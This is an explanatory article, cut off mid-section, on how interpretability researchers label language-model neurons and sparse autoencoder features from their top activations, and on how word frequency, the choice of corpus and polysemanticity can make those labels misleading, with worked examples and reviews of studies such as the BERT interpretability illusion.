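# How word frequency and multiple meanings distort feature labels taken from top activations

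## How do researchers label a neuron or feature from its top activations?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. While it processes a passage, it computes a very large set of internal numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. A common method is to pick one number, find the passages where it is highest, read ten or twenty of them, and write a short description, called a label, of what they share, such as "legal terms and court case references". Researchers use labels to search a model's internals by topic and to choose which parts to adjust to change how the model behaves.

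### Tokens, neurons and features

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Tide" is probably one token, and a rarer word such as "tidewrack" is probably several. The model processes tokens in stages called layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token. These numbers depend on the token and the text before it. A neuron is a built-in component of a layer. It adds up its inputs using learned weights and applies a simple function to the sum. Its output on a token is called its activation on that token.

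Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a possible explanation called superposition. This is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, meaning its own combination of neurons. The directions overlap slightly, so the scheme only works if most concepts are absent most of the time.

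A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find those directions. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that a layer of the model holds for one token. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder first computes an activation for each feature $i$ in a large dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

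The function ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is inactive unless $x$ lies far enough along the feature's encoder direction. A decoder then rebuilds $x$ as a sum of the active features, each with its own output direction:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

The weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training, which minimizes the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

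$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers impose this sparsity because each feature is more likely to match a single concept if only a few are active on each token. The right-hand term includes the length of the decoder direction, $\lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler design in which one matrix serves as both encoder and decoder.

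Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Researchers label neurons and SAE features the same way, so "unit" here means either.

### From a corpus to a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced automatic labeling, in which one language model writes labels for the neurons of another. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features and described their procedure in detail. To illustrate it, suppose feature 4127 of an SAE is active on words about tides.

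Researchers start with a corpus, a large body of text. Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for a total of 3.2 million tokens. They ran the model on every fragment, recorded the feature's activation on each token, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Feature 4127 is active on only 640 tokens. It activates strongly on "tide", "tides" and "tidal", and weakly on "ebb", "harbor", and "out" in a sentence about the tide going out.

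Next, the researchers rank the fragments by their highest activation and keep the top 20. For feature 4127, all 20 are passages about coasts and fishing that contain "tide" or "tidal". The number kept varies between studies. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, extracted ten 32-token sequences for each feature, while Templeton and colleagues drew the examples in their paper from the top 20 inputs.

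There is a practical reason to look at the top. Features are active so rarely that a handful of random passages would usually contain nothing to look at. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the activating passages at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for a typical SAE feature. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were not active even once in a sample of 10 million tokens. (Researchers can also sample from the whole range of a feature's activations, as Paulo and colleagues did.)

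A person then writes the label, or a language model called the explainer does. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments, with the activation on each token, and told it to suggest when the feature is active. Bills and colleagues listed the tokens one per line with the activation beside each, whereas the research group EleutherAI, in a blog post of July 2024, put markers around the active tokens and left the sentence otherwise intact. Van der Ben and colleagues prompted the explainer to describe the pattern common to all the examples in one or two sentences. For feature 4127, the explainer writes "references to ocean tides".

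The last step is to test the label on passages the explainer has not seen. Another language model, the scorer, receives the label and some new text and predicts where the feature is active. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, their scorer, five more high-activation fragments and five random ones, and scored each label by the correlation between predicted and real activations. They skipped any feature whose activation varied within fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the rarest features never received a label.

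Real labels are rougher than the one in the tide example. Cunningham and colleagues list labels for the first five features in one of their dictionaries. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

### Four ways to score a label

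The correlation that Cunningham and colleagues computed is the simulation score, which Bills and colleagues introduced. The scorer predicts an activation $\hat{a}_t$ for every token $t$, and the score is the Pearson correlation with the real activations $a_t$ over all the test tokens together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

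The bars mark averages. The score runs from −1 to 1, and chance is 0. Suppose feature 4127 has activation 9 on "tide", 3 on "out" and 0 on the other three tokens of "The tide was going out". A scorer given only the label predicts 10 on "tide" and 0 on the rest. The correlation is 0.94, even though the prediction misses the activation on "out".

Detection, which Paulo and colleagues proposed as a test that needs less compute, does not require token-by-token prediction. The scorer reads whole passages, some of which activate the feature, and decides which ones do. Researchers often score its answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages it accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. If the scorer accepts four out of five tide passages and wrongly accepts one out of five others, balanced accuracy is 0.8. Van der Ben and colleagues report the area under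 the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random active passage ranks above a random inactive one. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

Fuzzing, also from Paulo and colleagues, applies the same yes-or-no judgment to individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chance is again 0.5 with either measure. Projects differ in how they build the wrongly marked items. EleutherAI took passages in which the feature is active and marked the wrong tokens in some of them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that a typical scoring run on the website Neuronpedia has twenty activating windows of 17 tokens and five non-activating windows with marks at sampled positions.

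Purity, from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measures whether strong activations occur only on the concept in the label. A language model rates natural passages as 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly they express the concept, and the researchers discard the unclear 1s. They then order the remaining passages by the feature's activation and compute average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

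At each cut-off $j$ in the ordering, $p_j$ is the share of passages above the cut-off that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages that lie above it. If the first, second and fourth strongest passages for feature 4127 are about tides, the third is about football, and no other passage is about tides, the score is 0.92. The chance level varies with the share of concept passages in the sample and is roughly equal to it, so a feature with random activations would score about 0.1 if one passage in ten is about tides.

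All four scores reflect two ways a label can be wrong: it can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every case where the feature is active, but low precision because it also covers many where the feature is inactive. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision and low recall. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls precision "purity" and recall "coverage". A good score on any of these tests is imperfect evidence for a label, because Chen found that simple rules that ignore the label can sometimes score well too.

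### From vision neurons to public collections

The practice began with networks that process images. Researchers displayed the pictures that most strongly activated a neuron and named it after what they saw. Polysemantic neurons were already a problem for this method. Anthropic describes one in a classic vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label neurons because language models had become too large to inspect by hand. OpenAI released GPT-4's labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. The large majority of the labels scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored 0.8 or higher, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting.

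Cunningham and colleagues published their work on SAEs a few months later, in September 2023. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described in *Towards Monosemanticity* how they used SAEs to extract features from a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Labeling features in such numbers required cheaper methods. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about 1,300 dollars with an open model, compared with roughly 200,000 dollars for earlier methods.

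Most people now see these labels on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin created the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and at first ran an online game in which users wrote labels by hand. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the game collected more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. By March 2025 the site held over 50 million labels. As of 2026, it covers models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 4, and each feature's page shows its top activations and how often it is active.

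### Frequency, meaning and confounds

A feature's firing rate is the share of token positions at which its activation is above zero. Token frequency is the share of the corpus that a given token makes up. In the invented example, feature 4127 is active on 640 of 3.2 million tokens, a firing rate of 0.02%. If the token "tide" occurs 160 times, its token frequency is 0.005%, a quarter of the feature's firing rate. A feature's firing rate can also be much lower than a token's frequency, as when a feature is active on the fairly common word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

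A polysemous word has several meanings, as "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated kinds of input, such as the neuron Anthropic described that responds to both citations and Korean text. A unit can be active on only one sense of a polysemous word, and a polysemantic unit can respond to several words that have one meaning each.

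Mixing up these quantities is a problem because they tend to vary together, which creates confounds. A confound is a third factor that influences both things a researcher is comparing, so they appear related even if neither affects the other. Suppose features with high firing rates have better labels. If those features mostly respond to common words, and common words are easier to describe, word frequency could produce the whole pattern.

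Word frequency is a likely confound in almost any study of text because it varies so much. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. If the law held exactly for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the top 100 would make up about 46% of all text and the rarest 25,000 only about 6%. In a corpus of 3.2 million words, the most common word would occur about 280,000 times and the word at rank 25,000 about 11 times. A feature active only on the rarer word would fall short of the 20 fragments that Cunningham and colleagues required, so it would get no label.

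## Why can the strongest examples give the wrong picture?

The top 20 fragments for a feature are the ones that activate it most strongly. They look much like the rest if the feature responds to a single word, but if it responds to several, the mix of words at the top can be very different from the mix overall. The mix at the top depends on how often each word occurs and how much the feature's activation varies between occurrences of the same word.

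### Which words reach the top

Suppose word $w$ occurs $N_w$ times in a corpus. The feature's activation depends on the context as well as the word, so it differs between occurrences. Let $S_w(t)$ be the chance that an occurrence of $w$ has an activation above some threshold $t$. On average, $N_w S_w(t)$ occurrences of $w$ then lie above the threshold. Adding up the same quantity for every word $v$ gives the total number of tokens above it, so the expected share of $w$ among them is

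$$\text{share}_w(t) = \frac{N_w\, S_w(t)}{\sum_v N_v\, S_v(t)}$$

If each fragment has only one active token, keeping the top 20 is the same as setting the threshold so that the denominator equals 20. With the threshold at zero, the formula gives the word's share of all the feature's firings. As the threshold rises, the shares stay the same only if $S$ falls by the same proportion for every word.

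Two invented features show how much the shares can change. Both are active on "boat", a common word, and "catamaran", a rare one. The activations on each word follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and "spread" means its standard deviation.

For feature A, "boat" occurs 10,000 times with a mean activation of 5, and "catamaran" occurs 100 times with a mean of 8. The spread is 1 for both.

| Threshold | "boat" above it | "catamaran" above it | Share of "catamaran" |
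|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 6 | 1,587 | 98 | 6% |
| 7 | 228 | 84 | 27% |
| 8 | 13.5 | 50 | 79% |
| 8.86 (top 20) | 0.6 | 19.4 | 97% |

A researcher who reads the top 20 examples would label this feature "catamarans", although 99% of its firings are on "boat". This happens because, when two normal curves have the same spread, the ratio of their heights changes by a constant factor with each unit of activation. Here, each additional unit multiplies the ratio by $e^3$, or about 20, in favor of "catamaran". "Boat" is 100 times as common overall, but "catamaran" examples begin to outnumber "boat" examples just above an activation of 8.

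For feature B, "boat" occurs 100,000 times with a mean activation of 5 and a spread of 1.5, while "catamaran" occurs 100 times with a mean of 7 and a spread of 0.5. The rare word again activates the feature more strongly on average. It accounts for 0.1% of all firings and 0.5% of those above 7. At a threshold of 8, which is two spreads above the mean for both words, its share is back to 0.1%. Above 9, there are about 383 occurrences of "boat" and an average of 0.003 of "catamaran". The top 20 activations begin at 10.3, more than six spreads above the mean for "catamaran". All 20 fragments are therefore practically certain to contain "boat", and the researcher will not learn from them that "catamaran" matters.

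So the bias can go in either direction. At a high enough threshold, most of the top examples contain the word with the wider spread, whatever the means are, or the word with the higher mean if the spreads are equal. A reader can't tell from the 20 fragments which has happened, because in both cases they look like clean evidence for a simple label.

The size of the corpus also affects which examples rank highest, even if the mix of content stays the same. In a corpus a tenth as large, feature A's top 20 examples would include activations as low as 7.25, and "catamaran" would make up 39% of them. In a corpus ten times as large, it would make up 99.9%. Reading further down the ranking reduces this distortion only slowly. In the original corpus, "catamaran" still makes up 63% of the top 100 and about 10% of the top 1,000, which is ten times its share of all firings. Reweighting the examples can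 correct for some of this, but only if the sample includes weaker activations.

### Are real activations like this?

The share formula holds for any distribution, but the numbers above assume a normal one. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) provide some support for that assumption in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They recorded neuron activations in several language models on texts from labeled collections, such as news stories marked as sports or business, and examined each class of text separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, the activations for a class were almost perfectly symmetric on average. Their kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, averaged between 3.2 and 4.0 on the five collections, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Different classes also tended to have different means in the same neuron, as "boat" and "catamaran" do.

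This support is weaker than it looks because top activations come from the far tail. Haider and colleagues counted a neuron as practically normal if its cumulative distribution stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal one. Feature B's top 20 are the highest 0.02% of its activations, and a distribution could pass that test while differing greatly from normal in that range. The kurtosis values suggest somewhat heavier tails than normal. Heavier tails generally favor common words in the top activations, because these words have more chances to produce an extreme value.

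Haider and colleagues also read some of the texts at different activation levels. One neuron in Llama mostly responded to business news. Near the mean of its activations, the texts were about a bank's acquisition and company earnings. Near the upper edge, they were business stories about technology, such as Oracle's database sales. Anyone labeling this neuron from its top activations would probably have included technology in the label. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because the paper shows only three texts per level.

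Bricken and colleagues measured a shift of this kind in an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script. A computer can recognize Arabic script from its characters, so they could check millions of tokens without human judgment. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. By the share formula, a token of Arabic script is about 3,300 times as likely as another token to activate the feature at all, and about 38,000 times as likely to push it above 5. "Arabic script" is a good label for this feature, but the top 20 examples would not show that about a fifth of the tokens that activate it are something else.

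Top examples can miss a concept altogether, as neurons in the same model show. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 strongest examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one, in a neuron whose other examples were 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. Yet the neuron whose activations best matched those of the Arabic feature does respond to Arabic, as a small part of a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic is missing from its top 20 because other languages activate it more strongly or appear more often, much as "boat" keeps "catamaran" out of the top examples for feature B.

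Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing until someone reads the weaker activations. So a team member rated neurons and features from samples at every activation level, without knowing which were which. The ratings covered 412 activation ranges from 162 neurons and features. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what the neuron responded to. For features it was 12, and the team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. Even for features, the stronger activations fit the rater's description better than the weaker ones.

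Weaker activations often share a word with the stronger ones but not its meaning. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature in a news classifier that activates most strongly on stories about the space shuttle. It activates more weakly on "shuttled" in an unrelated story, and on "Enterprise" as the name of an aircraft carrier rather than a space shuttle. A label such as "the space shuttle program" fits the top examples but not the weaker ones.

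A very common word can also fill the examples. *From Input to Output* (2026) inserts the tokens of a model's vocabulary into short template sentences and records which ones activate a feature. One feature was activated by 22 tokens, none of which appeared in its 45 activation examples on Neuronpedia, where "the" was the dominant token. Another feature responded most to "endforeach", a PHP keyword that closes a loop. It was the strongest token in five of six templates and second in the sixth, but it was also missing from the stored examples. Since "endforeach" activates the feature strongly, the most likely explanation is that $N_w$ was close to zero, meaning that the text behind the examples had little or no PHP of this kind. However, the templates are artificial contexts, and these tokens might activate the features less in ordinary writing.

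### The argument over the Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the best-known SAE features prompted a dispute over whether this matters in practice. Templeton and colleagues found the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly active on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. They asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well the text fit the label for roughly 1,000 activations of this feature, and did the same for three other features. The text fit the label very well for strong activations, and less well as activations weakened.

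*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, points out that many activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are weak. Claude 3 Opus rated the text at a typical activation as irrelevant to the bridge. The label fits only at very high activations, which the critique estimates, by eye from a published graph, at less than 10% of the total. The critique compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water does in extreme cases rather than what it usually does.

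Templeton and colleagues had already offered several explanations for the weaker activations. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The SAE might have learned a slightly wrong direction, or other features might interfere. The label itself might also be slightly wrong, with the error visible only at low activations. If the weak activations come from interference, the label is right and the measurement is noisy, but if the label is wrong, it needs changing even though the strong examples support it.

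Their main defense is that the largest activations affect the model's output most. They also found that setting very weak activations to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. A reply posted below the critique suggests weighting each activation by its size, so that a bridge passage with an activation of 10 counts as much as ten unrelated passages with an activation of 1. The label would look much better by that measure.

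How much the weak activations matter depends on how the feature is used. To make a model talk about the bridge, researchers set the feature to several times its highest natural activation, so the label only needs to be accurate for the strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that shutting a system down whenever a "code error" feature is active would produce too many false alarms, because the feature is also active on much that is not a code error. A higher threshold would remove some false alarms but also miss some real errors.

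### Extreme examples are unusual in other ways

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticize the assumption, which researchers do not always test, that an input that strongly activates a neuron represents the neuron's ordinary behavior. They retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that detects images of random noise, in which the brightness of every pixel varies independently around a medium gray. A program that searches for the ideal input to this neuron may return a plain gray square, which is the most likely single image because gray is the most likely value for each pixel. But real noise images look like television static, and a plain gray square almost never occurs among them. If the image has 10,000 pixels and each is typically one standard deviation away from gray, the distance between the whole image and the gray square is almost always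 close to $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ standard deviations.

Top activations come from real passages, so the problem is milder for them than for inputs that a program invents, which may never occur in real text. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, raise the same concern about the SAE features of a model that generates music. The recording that activates a feature most may be unlike the recordings that usually activate it, so they label each feature from its top ten. Using ten protects against a single unusual recording, but all ten are still among the strongest activations. In feature A, "catamaran" makes up 99% of the top 10 and 97% of the top 20.

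### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The best-known experiment on misleading top examples predates SAEs for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once, and its final layer produces 768 numbers for a special token at the start of the sentence. Researchers often use these numbers to summarize the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that made it highest.

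The top sentences for neuron 221 differed across three collections of text run through the same model. In questions from the website Quora, they included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggested that the neuron responds to song titles, or perhaps to the way people phrase such questions. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have labelled the neuron with confidence, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

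To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

| Corpus | Content | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | Questions from Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | A random sample of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Toronto BookCorpus | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

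Annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw, such as a shared topic, a shared phrase or a similar length. Each set held the ten sentences that activated a neuron most, the ten that activated a random direction most (an arbitrary weighted combination of all 768 neurons), or ten random sentences from one corpus. Two annotators read each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top activations or random.

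| Kind of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in top activations were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences. But the patterns changed with the corpus. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

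The strongest evidence against the usual method comes from random directions. We have no reason to expect a random combination of neurons to represent a single concept, yet its top sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's. So, at least in BERT, a clear pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is not evidence that the unit is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers a narrow and peculiar part of language. Quora questions, encyclopedia passages and novels occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, and a simple linear classifier could distinguish most of the corpora using only the 768 coordinates. The same direction therefore leads to different sentences depending on where the corpus lies. In the share formula, changing the corpus changes every $N_w$, often to zero, so the top activations come from a different set of candidates.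 When corpora were compared in pairs, the ranges of their top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time.

This explains why the patterns differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the existence of patterns to local coherence, meaning that BERT places similar sentences near each other. The sentences that lie farthest in some direction are often neighbors, so they often share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. To test this, they compared how close the top sentences were to each other with how close each was to its nearest neighbors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two averaged 0.026 for units in which annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.0004$), but both numbers are small, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level in either Wikipedia corpus alone.

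The remaining cause is annotator error, because people tend to see patterns in noise. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

A few odd sentences also account for many of the top activations. In the Quora corpus, Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences by their average distance from all the others. The most distant 1% filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a single garbled question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. This is an example of the atypical extremes that Leavitt and Morcos warned about, and researchers labeling many neurons would keep reading the same strange sentences. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1%, and even the most distant 10%.

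Some of BERT's neurons keep part of their meaning across all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. If a token had nothing to do with a neuron, its count would rise or fall steadily across the five groups only 1.7% of the time. This happened for between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four corpora at once, which is small but far more than chance would produce. Many other neurons have a meaning in one corpus and lose it in the next, and looking at the top ten sentences is not enough to tell the two kinds apart.

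### How far the BERT result carries over

The samples are small. There were 25 neuron sets in total, with five to eight from each corpus, so a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to 93%. For random sentences, the range is 4% to 32%, so top activations clearly contain more patterns, but the exact figures are uncertain. BERT is also an old model, and the experiment used its final-layer summary of each whole sentence, whereas researchers today mostly label SAE features token by token. Bolukbasi and colleagues informally looked at two earlier layers and believed the illusion was there too.

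Nobody seems to have repeated the annotation experiment on a recent model. In the closest later test, van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores of individual SAE features change a great deal between corpora. This supports the concern about the choice of corpus, but it doesn't confirm the BERT figures, because the test measured scores and not what people see in the examples.

Later researchers have tended to attribute the illusion to polysemanticity. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites the BERT paper as showing that top examples can lead to conflicting results on different datasets because neurons are subtly polysemantic. If so, the illusion should be weaker in SAE features, which tend to be less polysemantic than neurons. But polysemanticity explains only why the labels conflict, not why each one looks so clean. Local coherence could make an SAE feature's top examples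 look clean too.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that make a particular next token more likely may escape the illusion. Such a neuron should have the same effect in any context, and its strongest prompts came from at least two different parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Requiring two sources is also a weak test, since Neuron 221 would have passed it if a pooled ranking had included one sentence from the novels and nine from Quora.

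### Scoring labels on random fragments

A simple way to check for this bias is to write a label from the top examples and then test it on ordinary ones, as Cunningham and colleagues did in 2023. Their usual score mixed strongly activating text fragments with random ones, so a scorer could do well just by telling the two groups apart. Bricken and colleagues also note that, for sparse features, scoring on such a mixture mostly tests whether a label separates large activations from zero.

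Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored the labels again on random fragments only. The scores fell substantially, as Bills and colleagues had found with neurons. SAE features still scored higher, especially in the early layers, than individual dimensions of the layer, random directions, and the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis.

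The obvious interpretation of the drop is that the labels describe the top activations and fit the rest poorly. That is probably part of it. But scores would fall on random fragments even if a label were equally accurate at every level, because of how correlation works. Suppose the real activation equals the label's prediction plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the correlation is

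$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

In a sample with many strong activations, $\sigma$ might be 3, and the correlation is 0.95. In a random sample with mostly weak activations, $\sigma$ might be 0.5, and the same label, with errors of the same size, has a correlation of 0.45.

Cunningham and colleagues expected an effect in this direction because each test used only 640 tokens, and a random sample of that size is unlikely to contain any strong activations unless the feature is very common. They thought random fragments would be the better test only with far more text than they used, so they kept the mixed score as their main measure.

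The comparison with the alternatives is more trustworthy than the size of the drop. Every method was tested on the same kind of fragments, and Cunningham and colleagues argue that the test was, if anything, harder on SAE features, because these are active on fewer tokens in a given fragment. The strong examples in the usual score are therefore probably not the only reason SAE features beat the alternatives. The accuracy of the labels outside the top activations is much less certain, since a low score on this test could come from a bad label or from a lack of strong activations. All the fragments also came from the same corpus as the examples behind the labels, so a label could do well on them and still fail on a different kind of text, as the labels for neuron 221 did.

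## How many features only detect particular words?

When the top examples for a feature all contain the same word, the feature may represent an idea that the word expresses, or it may only detect the word. Estimates of how many features only detect a word differ widely, even for the same SAEs. In one test of layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, about three quarters of the features responded to some word on its own. In another, only one of 24,576 features responded to a single word and little else.

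### Why common words get their own features

Training reduces an SAE's average error over many tokens, so a feature contributes more if it helps more often. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens and reduces the squared error by $\Delta$ each time, after subtracting the sparsity penalty, it lowers the training loss by $p\Delta$. A feature for a word that makes up 0.01% of the text, with $\Delta = 4$, lowers the loss by 0.0004. A feature for a subtler pattern that occurs on 0.0005% of tokens would need $\Delta = 80$ to match it. Because the dictionary has a limited number of features, training tends to favor features for common words.

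Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, make this argument for short phrases as well as single words. They find that some n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) in OpenWebText are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one. Feeding the model text in separate passages adds to the imbalance, because the first token of a passage has no text before it and so produces the same activation in every passage that starts with it. If that token is a common word, the SAE's training data contains many copies of the same vector.

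A feature for a word also requires activations on that word to be similar across contexts, and they are surprisingly similar. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens of a passage were generally enough to approximate GPT-2 Small's activations at every layer. They also compared the activation at the end of a passage with the activations for isolated tokens. In more than 20% of passages, the nearest match was the passage's own last token or a near-identical one, such as the same word with a capital letter. This was true even of Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

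The SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm examined also reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer active features. We'd expect this if SAEs memorize common words, but common words could be easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

### Testing features on isolated words

Dooms and Wilhelm tested a public set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 Small. They gave the model single tokens with no other text and used the results to predict which tokens would activate each feature. In layer 8, where we might expect more abstract features, 76% of features responded to at least one isolated token. For 39% of these features, the prediction matched the token that activated the feature most, and for 66% it matched at least one activating token. These are about 30% and 50% of all features in the layer. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features in SAEs of this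 size mostly reconstruct common single tokens.

The 76% is easy to misread because the test gives each feature many chances to activate. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If each token activated ten features on average, there would be about 500,000 activations, or an average of 20 per feature in the layer. A feature for sea travel in general would probably activate when the model is given "boat" by itself, and it would count towards the 76% even though it isn't a word detector.

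Dooms and Wilhelm also read the first 21 features in the layer and described each one. Nine respond to a single token, such as "in", "told" or "example". Four respond to a small group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and three respond to pairs of tokens, such as a number followed by "s" in "20s". The other five involve wider context or were hard to describe.

The remaining 24% of features in layer 8 respond to no isolated token, but some may still detect short phrases. One of the 21 features is active on the token after "sorry" or "apologize", a pattern that needs at least two tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore also tried the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. A minority of features responded to none of them. These showed "more interesting semantic behavior", although the paper doesn't describe them in detail. They may depend on information from much earlier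 in a passage, which six tokens can't include.

### A lookup table for every token

If word features exist because the SAE has to reconstruct words, they should become rarer when something else does that job. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this by adding a lookup table with one stored vector, $L(w)$, for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The reconstruction for a token $w$ with activation $x$ becomes

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + L(w) + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

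Each stored vector starts as the model's activation on that token with no context, and training then adjusts it. The formula for the feature activations $f_i(x)$ stays the same, but the features now have to account for only the difference that context makes.

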